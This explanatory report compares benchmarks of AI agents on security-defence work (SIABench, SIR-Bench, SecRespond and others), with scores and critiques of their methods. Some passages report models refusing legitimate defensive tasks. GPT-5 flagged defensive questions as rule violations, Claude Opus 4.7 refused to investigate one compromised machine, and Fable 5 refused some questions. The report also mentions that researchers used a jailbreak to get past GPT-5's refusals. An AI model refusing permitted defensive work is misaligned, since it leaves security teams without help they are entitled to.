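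Small differences between models mean little with only 31 questions. Resampling those questions gives a plausible range of 82.7% to 99.5% for Opus 4.8. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.6 tests on 23 July, Sol dropped from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna from 83.7% to 71.2%. Their account had passed an OpenAI identity check in the meantime, but they can't tell whether the check, a change in OpenAI's service or something else caused the drop.

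### How much the models could answer without the logs

The competition's questions and data had been public for nine years, so the models may have seen the answers in training. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the same questions without letting them search the logs, look anything up or run code. In one version, the models still received the correct answers to earlier questions, and in the other they saw only the question.

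The last column of the table, calculated from these results, estimates the share of points missed without tools that a model earned with them. For Opus 4.8, this is (93.9 − 74.8) ÷ (100 − 74.8), or 76%. The no-tools score comes from the version with earlier answers because the full test supplied those too.

| Model | Full test | No tools, earlier answers supplied | No tools, question only | Share of remaining points earned with tools |
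|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% | 50% |

Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could each earn at least half of the points from the question alone, so their scores on the full test are poor measures of how well they investigate. When also given the earlier answers, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about three quarters of the points without reading any logs.

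Kassianik and colleagues say the results are consistent with contamination but don't identify the mechanism. A model may have learned the published answers or guessed some of them from general knowledge of ransomware and hacking tools. The earlier answers may also give away later ones. The check also doesn't show that Opus 4.8 relied on memory when it had the logs. It may have found many of the same answers by searching the logs, and it earned roughly three quarters of the points it couldn't get without them.

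Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 14.6% when it had only the question, without tools. Most of its points therefore depended on the tools, so its full score is better evidence of investigative skill than Opus 4.8's higher score. But a low score without tools doesn't prove that a model never saw the answers. The model may avoid guessing when it has no evidence, or recall an answer only after seeing a related log entry. Fable 5 might also have refused some questions, as it did at least once in 5 of its 93 attempts on the full test.

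The results don't show which of the two Claude models is the better investigator. Opus 4.8 leads by 5.5 points on the full test, but Fable 5 leads by about ten on the share of remaining points. That share is only a rough measure, because the tests without tools were single runs and the remaining questions differ from model to model and may be harder than the others.

Even closely related models need separate checks for contamination. When given only the question, the three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 13.1%, 18.4% and 50.5%, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct for it. Kassianik and colleagues recommend testing models on private or new incidents, or changing the questions. Splunk has released two later versions of the competition, with 51 and 58 questions, but the researchers found no comparable results for several models on either.

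### SIABench: whole cases, one question at a time

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, shows what happens when nobody corrects the agent's earlier answers. Researchers at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency took 25 cases from websites that train security analysts. The cases have 229 questions between them, or about nine each:

- Eight cases use recorded network traffic.
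- Seven use copies of a computer's memory or disk.
- Six involve malicious files.
- Four involve phishing or server logs.

The agent works on a Linux machine with command-line tools and can install more. It receives one question at a time. For each question it plans a step, runs a command, summarises the output and decides what to do next, until it answers or gives up. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compares the agent's answers with the official ones.

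Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 81.7% of questions correctly per case, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in 5 cases. Both models date from 2025, and the paper appeared in March 2026.

The number of fully solved cases is low mostly because a model must answer every question in a case correctly. A model with an independent 81.7% chance of answering each of nine questions correctly would fully solve about 16% of cases, or four out of 25. Sonnet 4.5 did better than that because its errors were concentrated in certain cases. It answered 5 of 15 questions correctly on the one hard memory case and all ten on the one hard network case. For a security team, the number of fully solved cases may matter more than the average score, since one missed answer could leave the attacker a way back in.

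Errors also spread from one question to the next. The paper lists dependency between questions as the main reason both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 failed, ahead of badly written commands. For example, if the agent can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, it can't answer later questions about that PDF. In Boss of the SOC, the agent receives the earlier answers it needs, so this kind of failure largely disappears. This suggests that Boss of the SOC scores would be lower if agents had to rely on their own findings, although nobody has tested the same models both ways on the same case.

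Handling several questions at once also lowers scores. When the researchers gave GPT-5 all of a case's questions together, its average score fell by 11 to 15 percentage points in every category. The evidence and questions were the same, so the drop came from presenting the questions together. An agent in an open-ended investigation also has to pursue several lines of inquiry at once.

The individual questions are short tasks. Sonnet 4.5 averaged between four and five steps on questions it answered correctly, whether the case was easy, medium or hard, and about seven on those it got wrong. The extra steps are partly a sign that the agent was struggling.

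Older models often gave up. GPT-4o abandoned 26% of the questions, usually after four or five failed attempts, while Sonnet 4.5 abandoned fewer than 2%. Sonnet 4.5 answered 11% of the questions incorrectly and ran out of turns on another 5%. Wrong answers are more dangerous than unanswered questions for an analyst who relies on the agent, because nothing shows that they are wrong.

GPT-5 also flagged some of the defensive questions as violations of OpenAI's rules. The researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) so that GPT-5 would finish every case. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't show how it would perform for a security team that used it without a jailbreak.

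### Contamination and false alarms in SIABench

Solutions to all 25 cases are available online, so the researchers reworded the descriptions, removed names and renamed the files to make memorised answers harder to recall. They also tested three models on cases published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four such cases. On seven others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% right and GPT-4o got 37%.

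The paper concludes that contamination had little influence, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on both old and new cases. But both models did worse on the seven new cases than on the main set, where Claude averaged 71% and GPT-4o 58%. Some contamination could explain the drop, or the new cases may have been harder. GPT-5's result is more reassuring, although it comes from only 20 questions and most of its new cases were rated easy.

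SIABench has a separate test of alert triage, with 55 real attacks and 80 false alarms. The agent gets the alert and a section of the recorded network traffic. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the attacks and all 80 false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 attacks but treated seven false alarms as real.

GPT-5's result looks much better than its 9% false positive rate on AuditBench, where it had no tools. The SIABench task may be easier, because many of its false alarms come from recordings that contain no attack. A perfect result on 80 examples is also compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 4%, which would still produce about 40 false alarms in the earlier example of a queue with ten real attacks among 1,000 alerts.

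### Guidance that remains after rewording

The SIABench researchers tried to make the questions less leading. One original question asked for the internet address that ran a port scan, a search for ways into a machine. The new version first asks whether there is evidence of port scanning, and only then asks for the address. Fourteen security professionals and researchers rated such changes and, on average, agreed that the revised questions were closer to real investigations.

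The rewording helped in one example and hurt in another. With the original port scan question, GPT-4o-mini picked the wrong one of two addresses. With the new version, it examined the pattern of connections and picked the right one. In the other example, the original question mentioned that the attacker had visited a PHP file, a type of web page, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it by searching for PHP addresses. Without that clue, when the question referred only to "a file", the model searched for other file types and found nothing.

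Even the reworded questions tell the agent what to look for. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* acknowledges this and limits its claims to the work of a junior analyst who answers a senior colleague's questions. It does not cover experts' open-ended investigations.

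## Investigations without a guiding question

Two benchmarks published in April 2026 test agents without giving them a specific question to answer. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the best model flagged 3.8% of the malicious events in a set of Windows logs. In SIR-Bench, an agent built by Amazon recognised 97.1% of real attacks but found only 41.9% of the facts that required looking beyond the alert. The Cyber Defense Benchmark result understates the model's performance, and the SIR-Bench result is probably too high.

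There is little other evidence on this kind of work. GreyNoise, a security company that records attacks across the internet, wrote in November 2026 that most public cybersecurity benchmarks focus on attacking and few measure whether models can help defenders investigate.

### How the Cyber Defense Benchmark works

Chona and colleagues started with recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection, the OTRF Security-Datasets. A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out an attack technique. Software combines several procedures into a campaign, shifts the timestamps, and renames the machines and users. A model trained on the public recordings might still recognise an attack, but it couldn't recall the right timestamps. The 26 campaigns in the test cover 105 of the procedures, about four each.

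For each campaign, the agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. It searches them with SQL queries and submits the exact time of every event it classifies as malicious. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that the agent can make at most 50 queries and also receives a threat briefing. The briefing gives some indication of the threat, but the agent isn't told how many malicious events there are or where to find them. The logs don't change during the hunt, and the agent can only report what it finds.

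Ground truth comes from Sigma rules, which are detection rules written in a shared format. Each rule describes a pattern in log records that suggests an attack. A program compares the agent's timestamps with those of the events the rules flag as malicious.

Chona and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 3.8%. No run found every malicious event. Kassianik and colleagues measured 93.9% for a later model, Opus 4.8, on the guided questions of Boss of the SOC, but the two scores are on different scales.

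To pass, a model must reach at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for unsupervised use in a SOC. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach that on any.

### What exact timestamps measure

A model can miss almost all the events and still pass on several tactics, because some attacker actions leave far more records than others. Suppose the freight company's logs contained 1,000 malicious records, and 980 of them came from copying the contracts. An agent could then get these results:

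| Step | Tactic | Malicious records | Records flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login from abroad | Initial access | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Session on the file server | Lateral movement | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Scheduled task | Persistence | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Copying the contracts | Exfiltration | 980 | 28 | 2.9% |
| All steps | | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

This agent found every step of the break-in and passed three of the four tactics. Its overall recall is low almost entirely because it didn't list the copied files one by one, though an analyst could report the theft in a sentence. Scoring by exact timestamp therefore penalises an agent that understands an attack but lists only a few events from each step.

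Uneven numbers of records may not fully explain Opus 4.6's results, though. On a later version of the leaderboard, it found 4.49% of the malicious events. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that it averaged 46% across tactics, with 63% on its best tactic and 25% on Collection, the gathering of data to steal. If 25% was its lowest score, and each tactic score was a share of events, it would have found at least 25% of the events overall, well above 4.49%.

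The tactic score may count something broader than individual records, such as whether the agent found any trace of each procedure. Another possibility is that Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on some tactics, since the company behind the benchmark says that every model effectively missed whole categories of attack. This is less likely, because if Opus 4.6 scored at least 25% on the other tactics, the ones it missed would need to contain at least 82% of all malicious events.

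The tactic scores are probably a better guide to what the models understood, but they are still poor. Black Hat MEA gives Opus 4.6 a coverage score of 0.46 and GPT-5 a score of 0.17. A model that fails this benchmark could still be useful for raising the alarm, because one correctly flagged event may be enough to reveal an intruder and bring in human investigators. A security team that has to clean every affected machine needs many more events flagged.

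The use of Sigma rules also limits what the scores show. A security team that ran the same rules over its own logs would probably find most of these events, along with some false positives. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a model can find what existing software already detects automatically. An agent may also get no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule covers, although finding such events is one of the main reasons to hunt for threats. The headline scores measure only recall, so they don't show how many harmless events the agents flagged.

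### Stopping too early

The later leaderboard covers 11 models, none of which passed. It includes more than 880 runs, or about three per model on each campaign. It dates from April 2026, so it doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* names Claude Opus 4.7 among the models tested, so the older Opus 4.6 beat its successor.

The models that cost more to run found more events, but cost rose much faster than the number of events found. According to Black Hat MEA, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events at an average cost of $17.98 per run. GPT-5 found half as many for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19.

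Some models wrongly concluded that they had finished and stopped before using all their queries. Jacobs writes that this often happened with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each found about 2% of the events. An attacker gets a clear sign of success, such as administrator access to a machine, but a defender can't tell from the logs how many malicious events remain. Without a specific question to answer, the agent has to decide when to stop by judging whether its account of the attack is complete.

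This suggests a simple change to the harness that would require the agent to check for each kind of attacker activity before it finishes. The leaderboard doesn't measure how much that would help, because the models ran in a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls.

Simbian, which produced the benchmark, argues that models need a much more sophisticated harness. It sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting, so it benefits if customers believe that a model alone is not enough. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the benchmark's three authors.

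Kumar says Simbian has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems using some of these techniques. That figure isn't comparable with the benchmark scores, and the announcement gives no result for Simbian's product on the benchmark. Accuracy can also mislead when attacks are rare. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 real attacks, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99% accurate.

*HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting intrusions from a machine's logs, gives some separate support to Simbian's argument. It reports that harmless events hide the malicious ones even after software has narrowed the logs to the period around an attack. Models that read all these events at once tend to make mistakes, partly because they overlook information in the middle of a long text. Detection improved significantly when the model first picked out a small set of strong evidence, such as suspicious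 commands, and used it to guide the rest of its analysis. This shows that how a harness organises the search matters, but not that Simbian's harness works.

### SIR-Bench: recognising an attack and investigating it

In *SIR-Bench*, researchers at Amazon Web Services gave their agent an alert for each case, then scored both its triage of the alert and how much it discovered that wasn't in the alert. The agent uses an unnamed frontier model. The researchers tested only this agent, so the results don't show how it compares with others.

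The researchers took 129 incident patterns from Amazon's security response records, with customers' details removed. For each pattern, software built a similar cloud system and carried out the attack from a separate account. A language model then produced variations with different names, regions, times and methods. Security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or lacked enough evidence. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, such as legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack.

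The agent investigates with CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a cloud account, and with tools that list the account's users, permissions and machines. For each case, engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation should establish. They marked a fact as novel if it was missing from the alert, added independent evidence and required a tool to discover. If the alert warned about stolen credentials, for example, novel facts might include which other accounts the attacker entered, which files they opened and where they sent the data.

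The table shows the results for each category of case. The last row gives the overall figures, recalculated from the four categories with each weighted by its number of cases.

| Kind of case | Real attacks recognised | False alarms rejected | Novel facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
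| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| Overall, as reported | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |
| Overall, recalculated | 97.1% | 68.6% | 33.9% |

The reported 41.9% for novel facts is almost certainly wrong, because it equals the result for the best of the four categories and the other three were all lower. The paper also reports that the agent found at least five novel facts in 68.4% of attacks but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible because any attack with five also has three. The recalculated figure of about 34% is more credible, though it depends on the category results being correct.

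With either figure, the agent recognised nearly every attack but missed most of what the attacker had done. Differences between models or datasets can't explain this contrast, because the agent, logs and cases were the same. The two percentages still aren't directly comparable, since an agent could get half the verdicts right by guessing but would find no novel facts that way.

The agent's verdicts were also a poor guide to how thoroughly it had investigated. Across categories, it recognised 94% to 99% of attacks but found only 18% to 42% of the novel facts. In the malicious file cases, it gave the right verdict 96% of the time but found fewer than one in five of the novel facts.

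*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) provides further evidence that models can judge alerts well. Its fixed workflow identified malicious activity with 93% accuracy on average across several models. It wrongly flagged harmless activity as malicious in fewer than 1% of runs, although some models often reported uncertainty. Its searches were fairly narrow. Wang and colleagues saw a similar split in SecRespond between intrusions that raised alerts and those that didn't.

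### Why the agent missed so many facts

The agent missed these facts even though it used every tool that the researchers expected for each kind of attack. It had trouble choosing what to look up with those tools, or recognising what mattered in the results.

Missing logs may explain part of the low score on malicious files. CloudTrail records actions in the cloud account but not which programs run on a machine or which files they change. The researchers say this limits what any agent could find. But the engineers had already removed facts that an agent couldn't reasonably find in the available logs, so either they left some of these in or the agent missed evidence that was there. In the unauthorised access cases, where CloudTrail provides plenty of evidence, the agent still missed 58% of the novel facts.

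The scoring method could also be at fault. Software compares each expected fact with the statements in the agent's report by measuring how many words they share in the same order. It could reject a correct finding in unusual wording, or accept a statement with the wrong username because the other words matched. Its results matched human reviewers' judgments on 91.3% of findings, after the researchers chose the matching threshold that maximized agreement. If that rate held here and every disagreement were a correct finding that the software rejected, the agent's score would rise by about nine percentage points, but the agent would still have missed more than half of the novel facts.

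The agent also raises many false alarms. Its reported 73.4% rejection rate for harmless alerts matches the paper's count of 85 false alarms out of 319, but the category results imply about 100. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 real attacks, the agent would wrongly flag about 263 harmless alerts at the reported rate, or about 311 at the rate recalculated from the category results. An analyst would then have to check around 30 harmless alerts for every real attack.

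### The comparison with human analysts

According to the paper, experienced SOC analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By these figures, the agent is better than analysts at recognising attacks and about as good at rejecting false alarms. If the recalculated 68.6% is right, the agent's rejection rate for false alarms is just below the analysts' range.

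The human figures come from operational records of analysts handling real alerts under time pressure, not the benchmark's cases. Those alerts may have been easier or harder than the simulated ones. The records can also make analysts look better than they are, because when an analyst dismisses a real attack, the mistake is recorded only if someone discovers it later. In the simulated cases, the researchers knew about every attack the agent missed.

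The paper combines the two rates into an F-score, which it sets to give recognising attacks nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. It reports 0.942 for the agent and about 0.86 for the analysts. But the formula printed in the paper applies the weight to the wrong rate, which lowers the agent's score:

10 × 0.971 × 0.734 ÷ (9 × 0.971 + 0.734) ≈ 0.75

The standard formula swaps the two rates in the second half:

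10 × 0.971 × 0.734 ÷ (9 × 0.734 + 0.971) ≈ 0.94

The second result is close to the reported score, so the researchers probably used the standard formula but misprinted it. The analysts' score also fits this explanation. The midpoints of their two ranges give 0.86 with the standard formula and 0.76 with the printed one, which would put them slightly ahead of the agent.

A high F-score mostly reflects how many attacks the agent recognised. Using the recalculated false alarm rate instead of the reported one would add about 15 false alarms among the 319 harmless cases but lower the agent's score only to 0.93. A team with few analysts might weigh those false alarms much more heavily than the F-score does.

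The paper doesn't report how well humans find novel facts, the category where the agent did worst. The closest figure is an average overlap of 81.3% between the lists of novel facts that different engineers considered correct. But those engineers had a record of what the attacker did in the staged attacks they labelled, so their agreement doesn't show how much an analyst would discover from the alert alone. Finding a third of the facts might be far below what a good analyst would manage, or it might be normal for an analyst with many other alerts to handle.

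## Examining a compromised machine and planning its repair

SecRespond requires agents to plan how to repair the damage, whereas SIR-Bench stops once the agent has reported what happened. SecRespond tests agents on copies of ten compromised machines, and its results date from July 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 79.0% of the points for finding problems and 65.7% of those for planning repairs. GPT-5.5 earned 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and repaired everything on any machine.

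### The ten machines

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology set up ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and attacked each one over a network. They based the mix of attacks on 372 real compromised servers. Four attacks exploited poor configuration, such as a weak password, and four used a published software flaw. Another ran commands through an unprotected administration page, and the last used a malicious software package. All eight Linux attacks installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's machine to earn cryptocurrency, so the results cover this common crime much better than ransomware or espionage.

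After each attack, the researchers saved a copy of the disk, which the agent can read but not change. The agent works on a separate machine with command-line tools. It also receives a security product's alerts and any results from the product's scans for software flaws and unsafe settings. From this evidence, it must write separate reports on the intrusion, the software flaws and the unsafe settings, as well as a repair plan and a progress log.

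The agent gets no specific question, but it knows that someone broke in, can start from the alerts, and can see from the required reports what kinds of problem to cover. The researchers designed the attacks so that only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts. The rest left changed files and settings that an agent can find only by searching the disk.

### How one checkpoint is scored

Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, between 20 and 45 per machine. Each one covers something that a thorough responder should find, explain or fix. Most have two scores:

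- Detection is worth up to 3 points: one for identifying the problem, one for citing evidence such as a file path or log entry, and one for linking it correctly to the attack.
- Planning is worth up to 2 points: one for a correct repair and one for a complete repair, which includes checking that it worked and considering side effects.

An agent gets zero for detection if it invents a file or software flaw, and zero for planning if it fails to warn that its repair could destroy data or interrupt a service.

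On one Linux machine, the attacker changed .bashrc, a file of commands that run when a user opens a command line. To earn all 3 detection points, an agent would have to report the change, cite the file and explain that the attacker used it to keep access. A plan to delete the attacker's commands would earn 1 of the 2 planning points. The plan could earn the second by also saying to back up the file first, then open a new session and confirm that nothing malicious starts.

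Three AI judges score every checkpoint separately, and the benchmark uses their average. For the .bashrc change, three of the models received these scores:

| Model | Detection, out of 3 | Planning, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.00 (100%) | 2.00 (100%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 (100%) | 0.67 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (0%) |

GPT-5.5's 0.67 means the three judges gave it a total of two out of six possible planning points. A model's score for a machine is the average of its checkpoint percentages, and its overall score is the average across machines.

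The detection and planning percentages measure different things. A plan with a correct repair for every problem but no follow-up checks would score only 50% on planning. An agent that misses a problem will usually lose the planning points for it too. Wang and colleagues tell users in the dataset's documentation not to combine the two scores, although they report a combined score of 72.4% for Opus 4.7 in their paper.

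### Results for 23 models

All the models used the same harness, an open-source program called OpenCode, with reasoning turned on. The cost is the average for one machine.

| Model | Detection | Planning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine machines) | 79.0% | 65.7% | $8.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | $5.42 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | $1.05 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | $0.88 |
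| Qwen3.7 Plus | 75.6% | 58.8% | $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 59.1% | $5.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 72.5% | 40.7% | $38.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | $4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | $3.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.5% | 56.4% | $6.91 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 68.4% | 48.3% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 66.2% | 37.1% | $28.70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.8% | 43.0% | $0.47 |
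| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 45.9% | $0.53 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 63.5% | 44.0% | $0.26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.1% | 50.7% | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 33.2% | $1.23 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 40.0% | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.2% | 43.6% | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 32.9% | $0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | $2.48 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% | $0.12 |

Opus 4.7's average leaves out one machine because the model refused, on safety grounds, to investigate the malicious software package. Opus 4.7 would still lead if every model were scored on only the other nine machines. If the refusal counted as zero, its scores would fall to 71.1% and 59.2%, and it would rank eighth on detection.

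Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. The difference was smallest for Sonnet 4.5, at 8.5 percentage points, and largest for GPT-5.5, at 34.7. On a machine attacked through a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used logging software, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection and 33.3% for planning.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to incomplete repairs rather than wrong ones. The models' plans typically included stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but omitted later steps such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the company's own services still worked. Some of these omissions may be easy to correct, since a written procedure from experienced responders raised many of the planning scores.

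Neither higher spending nor longer runs reliably produced better results. Qwen3.7 Plus came within 3.4 points of Opus 4.7 on detection and 6.9 on planning, at about a twenty-sixth of the cost. DeepSeek V3.2 took the most steps, averaging 47, and GPT-5.4 took the fewest, averaging about nine, but their detection scores were within two points of each other.

Newer versions usually scored higher. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, detection rose from 69.5% to 79.0% and planning from 56.4% to 65.7%. These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

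### Visible traces and persistence mechanisms

The checkpoints fall into five categories. The table's averages cover all 23 models, and its last column shows the results of a conventional scanner that searched the same disks.

| Category | Average detection | Best detection | Average planning | Scanner's detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs, files and network addresses | 75.4% | 88.4% (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 46.7% | 43.6% |
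| Persistence mechanisms | 58.8% | 79.0% (Qwen3.7 Max) | 36.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe settings | 69.1% | 84.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 55.3% | 20.7% |
| Software flaws | 63.3% | 86.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | 59.9% | 75.5% (GLM-5.1) | 31.8% | Not scored |

The models were much better at finding malicious programs, files and addresses than persistence mechanisms. Wang and colleagues explain that the models tended to follow the alerts instead of searching the whole machine. A running cryptominer uses the processor and connects to an outside server, which is activity that security software can detect, but a persistence mechanism may be a single line in a startup file that does nothing until the next login.

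The models' plans for removing persistence mechanisms were also weak, with a best score of 49.4% from Qwen3.7 Plus. This seems to be mainly because the models had found fewer of these mechanisms. In both of the first two categories, the average planning score was about 62% of the average detection score, so the models seem to have planned repairs about as well for the persistence mechanisms they found as for other malicious items. This comparison is rough because some checkpoints have only a detection score or only a planning score.

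The planning score for response quality is low for a different reason. Many of its checkpoints require verification steps, such as restarting a service and confirming that it works, and the models rarely included these steps, even after finding the problem.

### One attack from break-in to repair plan

SSH-Miner, the case with the .bashrc change, is one of the simpler attacks. The server accepted remote logins through SSH, the usual remote access service on Linux, and its administrator account had a weak password. The attacker guessed the password with a tool called Hydra, installed a cryptominer and cleared the login log. There were three persistence mechanisms:

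- a scheduled task
- a system service disguised as an update helper
- the change to .bashrc

The agent received five alerts, which covered the successful password guessing, the miner, its outgoing connection, the scheduled task and a change to the programs that start automatically. The .bashrc change raised no alert.

All 23 models found the miner, the scheduled task and the disguised service, and all worked out that the attacker had guessed an SSH password. Only eight found the .bashrc change, including all four GPT models but only one of the five Claude models, Opus 4.7. Only Kimi K2.5 earned any detection points for the traces of Hydra. Nearly all the models scored close to zero on a checkpoint for searching the whole machine for persistence mechanisms.

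GPT-5.5 received full detection marks for all three persistence mechanisms, but at most 0.67 of the 2 planning points for each. Sonnet 4.5's plan earned full marks for removing the disguised service and 1.33 points for the scheduled task, but the model never found the .bashrc change. An administrator who followed its plan would have left the attacker's commands in .bashrc, and they would have run at the next login.

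Opus 4.7 wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 83.3%, with full marks for removing all three persistence mechanisms. It got no planning points for blocking the attacker's address and only 0.33 out of 2 for restarting services and checking that they worked. Failing to block the address is probably less serious than leaving a persistence mechanism behind, because an attacker can switch to another address. But SecRespond gives every checkpoint the same weight, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the plan would keep the attacker out.

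The checklist may also undervalue a more drastic repair, such as wiping the server and reinstalling everything. A plan like this could lose points for not going through the attacker's changes one by one, even if it would remove every change.

### Simple and complex attacks

The models did best on the Log4j machine, where detection averaged 85%. On the four machines that Wang and colleagues call the hardest, detection averaged between 58% and 65%. The attacks on those machines involved more services or programming languages and better-disguised persistence mechanisms.

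Complexity may not be the only reason. The Log4j flaw is famous, and the security product's scan had already identified it. Two of the four hardest machines run Windows, and the agents had to search Windows records from a Linux machine with basic text tools. Ten machines are too few to separate these causes.

Planning scores were less closely related to complexity. They averaged 56% on the Log4j machine and 28% on a Windows web server, the hardest machine to repair. But the averages were nearly equal on SSH-Miner (47%) and one of the four hardest machines (46%), which has almost twice as many checkpoints. The models often left the repair unfinished even on a simple case.

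On the other Windows machine, the attacker guessed a helpdesk worker's password and then took full control through a service with weak permissions. Almost every model found the disguised service and scheduled task that the attacker added afterwards, but very few worked out how the attacker had got in. Only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing the weak password and the permissions. Most of the other plans would have removed the attacker's programs but left the attacker able to return the same way.

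The instructions for the Windows machines tell the agent to check places such as scheduled tasks and to decode any hidden commands it finds there. Even so, the models only occasionally recovered the encoded commands on the web server. Some failures therefore come from difficulty reading the evidence, and a better list of questions might not prevent them.

### Comparison with a conventional scanner

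The scanner is a commercial product that checks a copy of the disk against fixed rules. It looks for known malware, software versions with published flaws, unsafe settings and exposed passwords. It does not reconstruct the attack or suggest repairs.

The scanner scored 2.1% on persistence mechanisms, while even the weakest model scored 38.4%. The comparison favours the agents, because they also had the security product's alerts, some of which pointed directly to persistence mechanisms. The scanner would also struggle to earn the point for linking a finding to the attack, but that point is only a third of the detection score, so it must have missed nearly all of the persistence mechanisms.

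For software flaws, the scanner's 50.0% was much closer to the models' average of 63.3%. GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 scored below the scanner. Checking installed versions against a list of known flaws is routine work that a scanner can do without a language model.

### How reliable the AI judges are

The three judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each compared the agents' reports with the checklist and had to quote the text that justified its score. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.87.

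All three judges were also among the models tested, so they could have favoured their own answers or those of related models. Wang and colleagues found no noticeable sign of this. The GPT judge was the strictest, with every developer's models. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, two of which finished in the top five on detection, but none of the judges was a Qwen model.

The researchers then asked a security expert to score ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores and the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by 0.15 points on average. The judges were slightly stricter.

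This is good evidence that the judges applied the checklist much as a specialist would. But many decisions are easy, such as whether a report mentions .bashrc, and these can raise the correlation. Deciding whether a repair is complete takes more judgement, so agreement may be weaker on planning. The paper reports that 98% of the scores were within one point of the expert's, which is a loose standard when planning is worth only 2 points. Only one expert scored the reports, so the results don't show how much two specialists would have disagreed.

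Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on detection, a difference too small to mean much. Grading errors of that size couldn't explain the 34.7-point gap between GPT-5.5's detection and planning scores.

### Frozen disks and untested repairs

A frozen disk makes the test repeatable, but the agent can't see which programs are running or watch their network connections, and it could miss malicious code that exists only in memory. Unlike in a real investigation, the attacker doesn't react and no evidence disappears while the agent works.

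The benchmark ends with the written repair plan, and nobody carries it out. The judges decide whether a repair looks correct and complete, so a command could earn full marks and still fail on the real server. The instructions for the Windows machines tell the agent to write as if another agent will run every command unsupervised, and require it to label each step with its risk and whether it needs a person's approval.

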